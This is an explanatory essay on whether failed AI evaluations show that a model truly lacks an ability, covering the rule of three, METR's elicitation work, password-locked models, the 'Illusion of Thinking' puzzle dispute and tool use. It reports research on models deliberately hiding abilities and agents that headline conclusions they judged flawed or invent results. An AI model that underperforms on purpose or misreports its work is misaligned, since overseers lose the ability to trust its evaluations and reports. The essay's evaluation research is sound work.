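p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

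| Runs, all failed | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |

A few failures therefore rule out very little. The ChatGPT agent's 16 failed attempts at OpenAI's simulated break-in, for example, were compatible with a success rate of up to 17%.

The rule assumes independent runs. If one server outage spoils 20 runs, they provide about as much evidence as a single run. If the runs cover different tasks, the limit applies to the average success rate, and the agent might do much better on a few of the tasks. A low limit may also be less reassuring than it looks if retrying is easy, since an agent that succeeds 3% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

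Above all, a limit on a model's success rate applies only to the set-up tested. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave models part of a long logical formula and 32 rows of data, and asked for the formula's next term. The answer was a choice of three variables out of 12, so a random guess had a 1 in 220 chance of being right. To find the answer, the model had to work out what the known terms contributed to each row and cancel that contribution. With 255 known terms and no tools, Claude Opus 4.8 got 0 of 100 problems right, so by the rule of three its success rate was below about 3%. When it could write and run code, it got 49 of 50 right on problems from the same set.

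Both results are sound. Opus 4.8 almost certainly could not do this calculation reliably in its own text, at least with the prompt and reasoning setting the researchers used. But an evaluator who reported only the first result, as "the model cannot solve these problems", would have been badly wrong about what an agent running on the model could do.

### METR's record of fixable failures

In 2024, METR found that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, did no better than the best public model it had already tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities" from these results. When METR later tested an early version of o1, it judged that about 70% of the observed failures were likely spurious, meaning easy to fix and unrelated to the model's underlying ability.

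The 70% comes from people classifying failures, not from fixing them and rerunning the tasks. In an online discussion of the o1 results, a METR researcher cautioned that METR applied the label "spurious" broadly, including to many problems that small changes to the scaffold probably wouldn't solve. The researcher guessed, without citing published data, that about half of the problems METR had called spurious in earlier models were fixable with little effort. If that also held for o1, about 35% of the observed failures (half of 70%) would have been easy to fix. The share of runs that would then have succeeded could be lower, because an agent can get past one problem and fail at the next.

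Still, some practical evidence suggested that the early results understated these models' abilities. The same researcher said that a few days of work had substantially improved o1-preview's performance as an agent, and that outside scaffolds improved its coding further after its release.

In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven tasks as problematic, for example because they were ambiguous or required something the agent did not have. Removing those tasks raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, or 28%. GPT-5's rose by the same proportion, so the faulty tasks had not distorted the comparison between the two models. METR calls this procedure "highly biased" because it looked for faults only in failed runs. Even so, the change was small compared with the uncertainty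 in the original estimate, which ranged from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

METR also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. If METR had used only this scaffold, it would have greatly underestimated the model. Under its 2024 guidelines, evaluators should therefore use whichever version of the agent performs best. An average over good and bad scaffolds would be a poor measure of what the model can do.

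### Fine-tuning as a test of hidden ability

Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a small set of examples, can bring out abilities that prompts and scaffolds miss, since those leave the model unchanged. If a model succeeds on new problems after only a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already, because a few examples are unlikely to teach a complex skill. Success after thousands of examples is much weaker evidence of this, because the model may have learned the skill from them.

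To test how well training reveals hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models by training them to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each model performed at its full ability. The researchers then tried to train the models to perform as well without it. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough, and training on one kind of task sometimes improved performance on others. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and needs no demonstrations, often worked too. But fine-tuning could be unreliable without good demonstrations, which is a problem if the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing them.

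In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues used a lock that was harder to undo. Prompting still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. An evaluator who tried only prompting would have concluded that the model couldn't write the programs.

Researchers created these locks on purpose, and abilities hidden for other reasons may be easier or harder to recover. But the experiments show that a model can fail under many prompts and still have the ability. METR suggests using locked models to test the evaluators as well. If a team's normal procedure can't find a deliberately hidden ability, its failure to find one in an ordinary model is weaker evidence that the ability is absent.

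A fair fine-tuning test uses separate problems for training and testing, and applies the same training to a weaker model known to lack the skill. If the weaker model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill. If neither model improves, the examples may have been poor or too few, so this result also shows a limit only for that set-up.

Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a company's best model. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically. A model might also fail deliberately, which is another reason not to treat failures as proof of inability.

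### Apple's claim of a reasoning collapse

The best-known dispute over an alleged inability began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Apple tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and other reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They used four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder one step at a time. Most of the argument has been about two of these puzzles.

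In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. Only one disk may move at a time, and never onto a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

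On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached this size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities and may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

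### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, attributed the failures to the experiment's design. The models had to list every move but could write at most 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks takes some 330,000. In a replication posted online, a model stopped partway and wrote that it did so to avoid making the answer too long. Such a run looks like a failure of reasoning if the grader checks only the list of moves.

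This objection is correct for the largest puzzles. But eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that most of the collapses came well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40. An illegal move at that point is a mistake, whatever the model predicts about the length of the answer. In a later version of their paper, they dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

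Lawsen's second objection is decisive for some of the River Crossing puzzles in the original study. Those with six or more pairs and a boat for three people have no solution, so the models were certain to fail them. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles too, but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each puzzle. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably solved some with 100 pairs. Those puzzles are easier than their number of pairs suggests, because the boat holds four, so one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time without anyone leaving their own agent. The result still shows that the model could list nearly 200 correct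 moves. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

Gemini also had little trouble with the solvable puzzles for a two-person boat, the boat size Shojaee and colleagues used with three pairs. The early River Crossing failures therefore did not reflect a limit of reasoning models in general, though they may have reflected a real limit of the models Apple tested.

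Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the need for a long answer in the Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, so output length was not the only obstacle. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They struggled with four or more disks and often moved the same disks back and forth.

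### Small errors in long solutions

A model can understand a method and still fail to carry it out hundreds of times without a slip. If it chooses each move correctly 99% of the time, and one error ruins the solution, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

- five disks: 0.99³¹ ≈ 73%
- eight disks: 0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 8%
- ten disks: 0.99¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.003%

This would look like a sudden collapse even though the models were equally good at every move. It would also explain why giving them the method did not help, since their problem was executing it.

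Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most probable next token. Its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. It did slightly better with normal sampling, solving 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not the accumulation of small errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are better evidence that accumulated errors alone don't explain the failures. It got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate would not usually produce that pattern, so larger puzzles probably made the individual moves harder too.

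*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that corrects the small errors. The system splits a Hanoi puzzle into single moves, asks a model for each move several times, and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead. It also discards responses that show signs of trouble. It completed more than a million moves, about what 20 disks require, without a mistake.

Voting is powerful because errors become rare very quickly as k grows. If the model is right with probability p, its votes are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong move, then

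probability of accepting the wrong move = 1 ÷ [1 + (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ]

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the chance of an error on any one move is about one in 96 million. The chance of completing 20 disks without an error is then about 99%, compared with practically zero for a single answer per move.

The result shows that the model could choose each move, but not that it could manage the whole solution alone, because the scaffold divides the puzzle into steps and prevents an early mistake from affecting later ones. *LEAD* (2026) similarly divides Hanoi and another of Apple's puzzles into steps, and has the model write both its move and the resulting position. This distinguishes choosing the wrong move from losing track of the pieces, two errors that a final score combines.

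### Letting the models use code

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the accuracy precisely. The models evidently knew the method, but they may have remembered the program, since it is a standard exercise.

Several groups then gave models tools. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan accepted that performance collapsed but attributed the collapse to features of the experiment. The news site The Decoder reports that models in the group's own experiments solved harder puzzles once they had tools. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025), Song, Yue and Zhang report that reasoning models with tools outperformed models without step-by-step reasoning on both easier and harder tasks.

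Shojaee and colleagues reply that they left out tools on purpose. A mathematics teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands integration. Likewise, running a memorised Hanoi program reveals little about a model's reasoning. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it narrows the conclusion to how well models carry out long procedures in their own text. Testing what an agent can accomplish requires letting it use a computer.

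METR's guidelines make the same distinction. They list trouble with mental arithmetic or logic as a real failure when the agent has no alternative. If the agent could have used code but did the calculation in its own text, they put the failure in the middle category, tradeoffs.

The experiments by Koplow and colleagues are more informative than the Hanoi programs because they used randomly generated formulas, so the models can't have memorised the answers. They also tested why tools helped. After two small Qwen models had solved a problem by running code, they had to solve the next one with their working program still in view but no way to run it. Their accuracy fell to 0.2% and 0.4%, about the same as guessing, and three chances to revise their answers did not help. The benefit of tools therefore came from running the code.

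Part of Apple's finding has therefore held up. The models of 2025 did fail at long, exact procedures well within their output limits, and Koplow and colleagues found a similar collapse in newer models on a different task. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten problems with 15 known terms, but only 1 of 100 with 255. However, the inference from this weakness to a fundamental barrier to general reasoning has not held up. Koplow and colleagues write that reported solutions to open problems suggest that reasoning models have some ability to solve problems unlike those they trained on. They cite the solution that OpenAI has claimed for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

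It is still unclear why the model's reasoning drops near the point of collapse. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also saw this drop, and think the model recognised that the puzzle was beyond its ability. It could equally have given up on a puzzle it could have solved. Comparing how the model responds to an instruction to continue and to an uninformative message of the same length would help to separate these explanations.

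### Failures that recur across scaffolds

Evaluators sometimes argue that if a failure appears under several scaffolds, it must come from the model. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* relies on this argument. The researchers had eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempt 100 scientific research tasks once, and a judging agent looked for 45 kinds of failure. The most common, in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway. In one run, an agent claimed that a simple forecasting model beat a neural network by 22.4%. In its review section, the agent called the finding "uninterpretable" because the neural network had almost certainly not trained properly, but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

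The same failures recurred in all eight combinations, and the researchers conclude that the models lack a "metacognitive loop", the ability to check their work and act on what they find. They attribute this deficit to the models rather than to any particular scaffold.

The design can't support that conclusion, because no model ran with more than one scaffold. Six models used Claude Code, GPT-5 mini used Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash used Gemini CLI. To separate the effects of model and scaffold, the researchers would have had to run at least some models with several scaffolds.

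Even then, a recurring failure could come from something all the scaffolds share. Every agent here had to review its own report, but none of the systems required it to act on the review. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest, but did not test, a system that rejects the report until the agent fixes the flaw or changes the claim. If such a rule removed most of these failures, it would show that the agents could already correct their work but did not do so unless required.

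Recurrence is also less surprising when failures are this common. The judge found about 16 of the 45 kinds of failure in the average run, so with 100 runs per combination, the frequent kinds were almost certain to appear in every combination.

The differences between models are better evidence about the models. The judge recorded invented results in only three runs each by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 by Qwen3.7 Max. All three used Claude Code on the same tasks, so the scaffold alone can't explain the gap, though it may have contributed, since Anthropic tuned Claude Code for its own models.

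If a model fails a task under several scaffolds, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability, and the evidence is stronger the more the scaffolds differ in ways that could plausibly matter. For example, if three scaffolds all fail to pass images to the model, testing with all three is no better than testing with one for finding out whether the model can solve a visual puzzle.

### When a newer model succeeds

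The opposite mistake is to conclude from a newer model's success that evaluators had failed to bring out the older model's ability. The newer model may simply be more capable, so its success is not evidence that the older one had a hidden ability. The newer model's success usually does show that the task is possible and, if it used the old set-up, that the set-up did not make success impossible for every model.

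The direct test is to rerun the older model with whatever else changed. On CORE-Bench, for example, Claude Code greatly improved Claude Opus 4.5's score but lowered Opus 4.1's, so the newer scaffold did not reveal any hidden ability in Opus 4.1.

Sometimes the test suggests that an older model has the ability, even though it fails more often than a newer one. In the hacking tasks with placebo messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed a value that Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always found, but Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always found it too once it had a hint about the network.

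METR's guidelines propose a systematic check on such claims. When evaluators publish a result, they should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and do not expect another team to do so. Later, another team should try. If it succeeds with the same model, the original failures did not show a lack of ability. If it fails after a serious attempt with new tools and methods, the claim of inability becomes more credible, though only for the set-ups tried so far.
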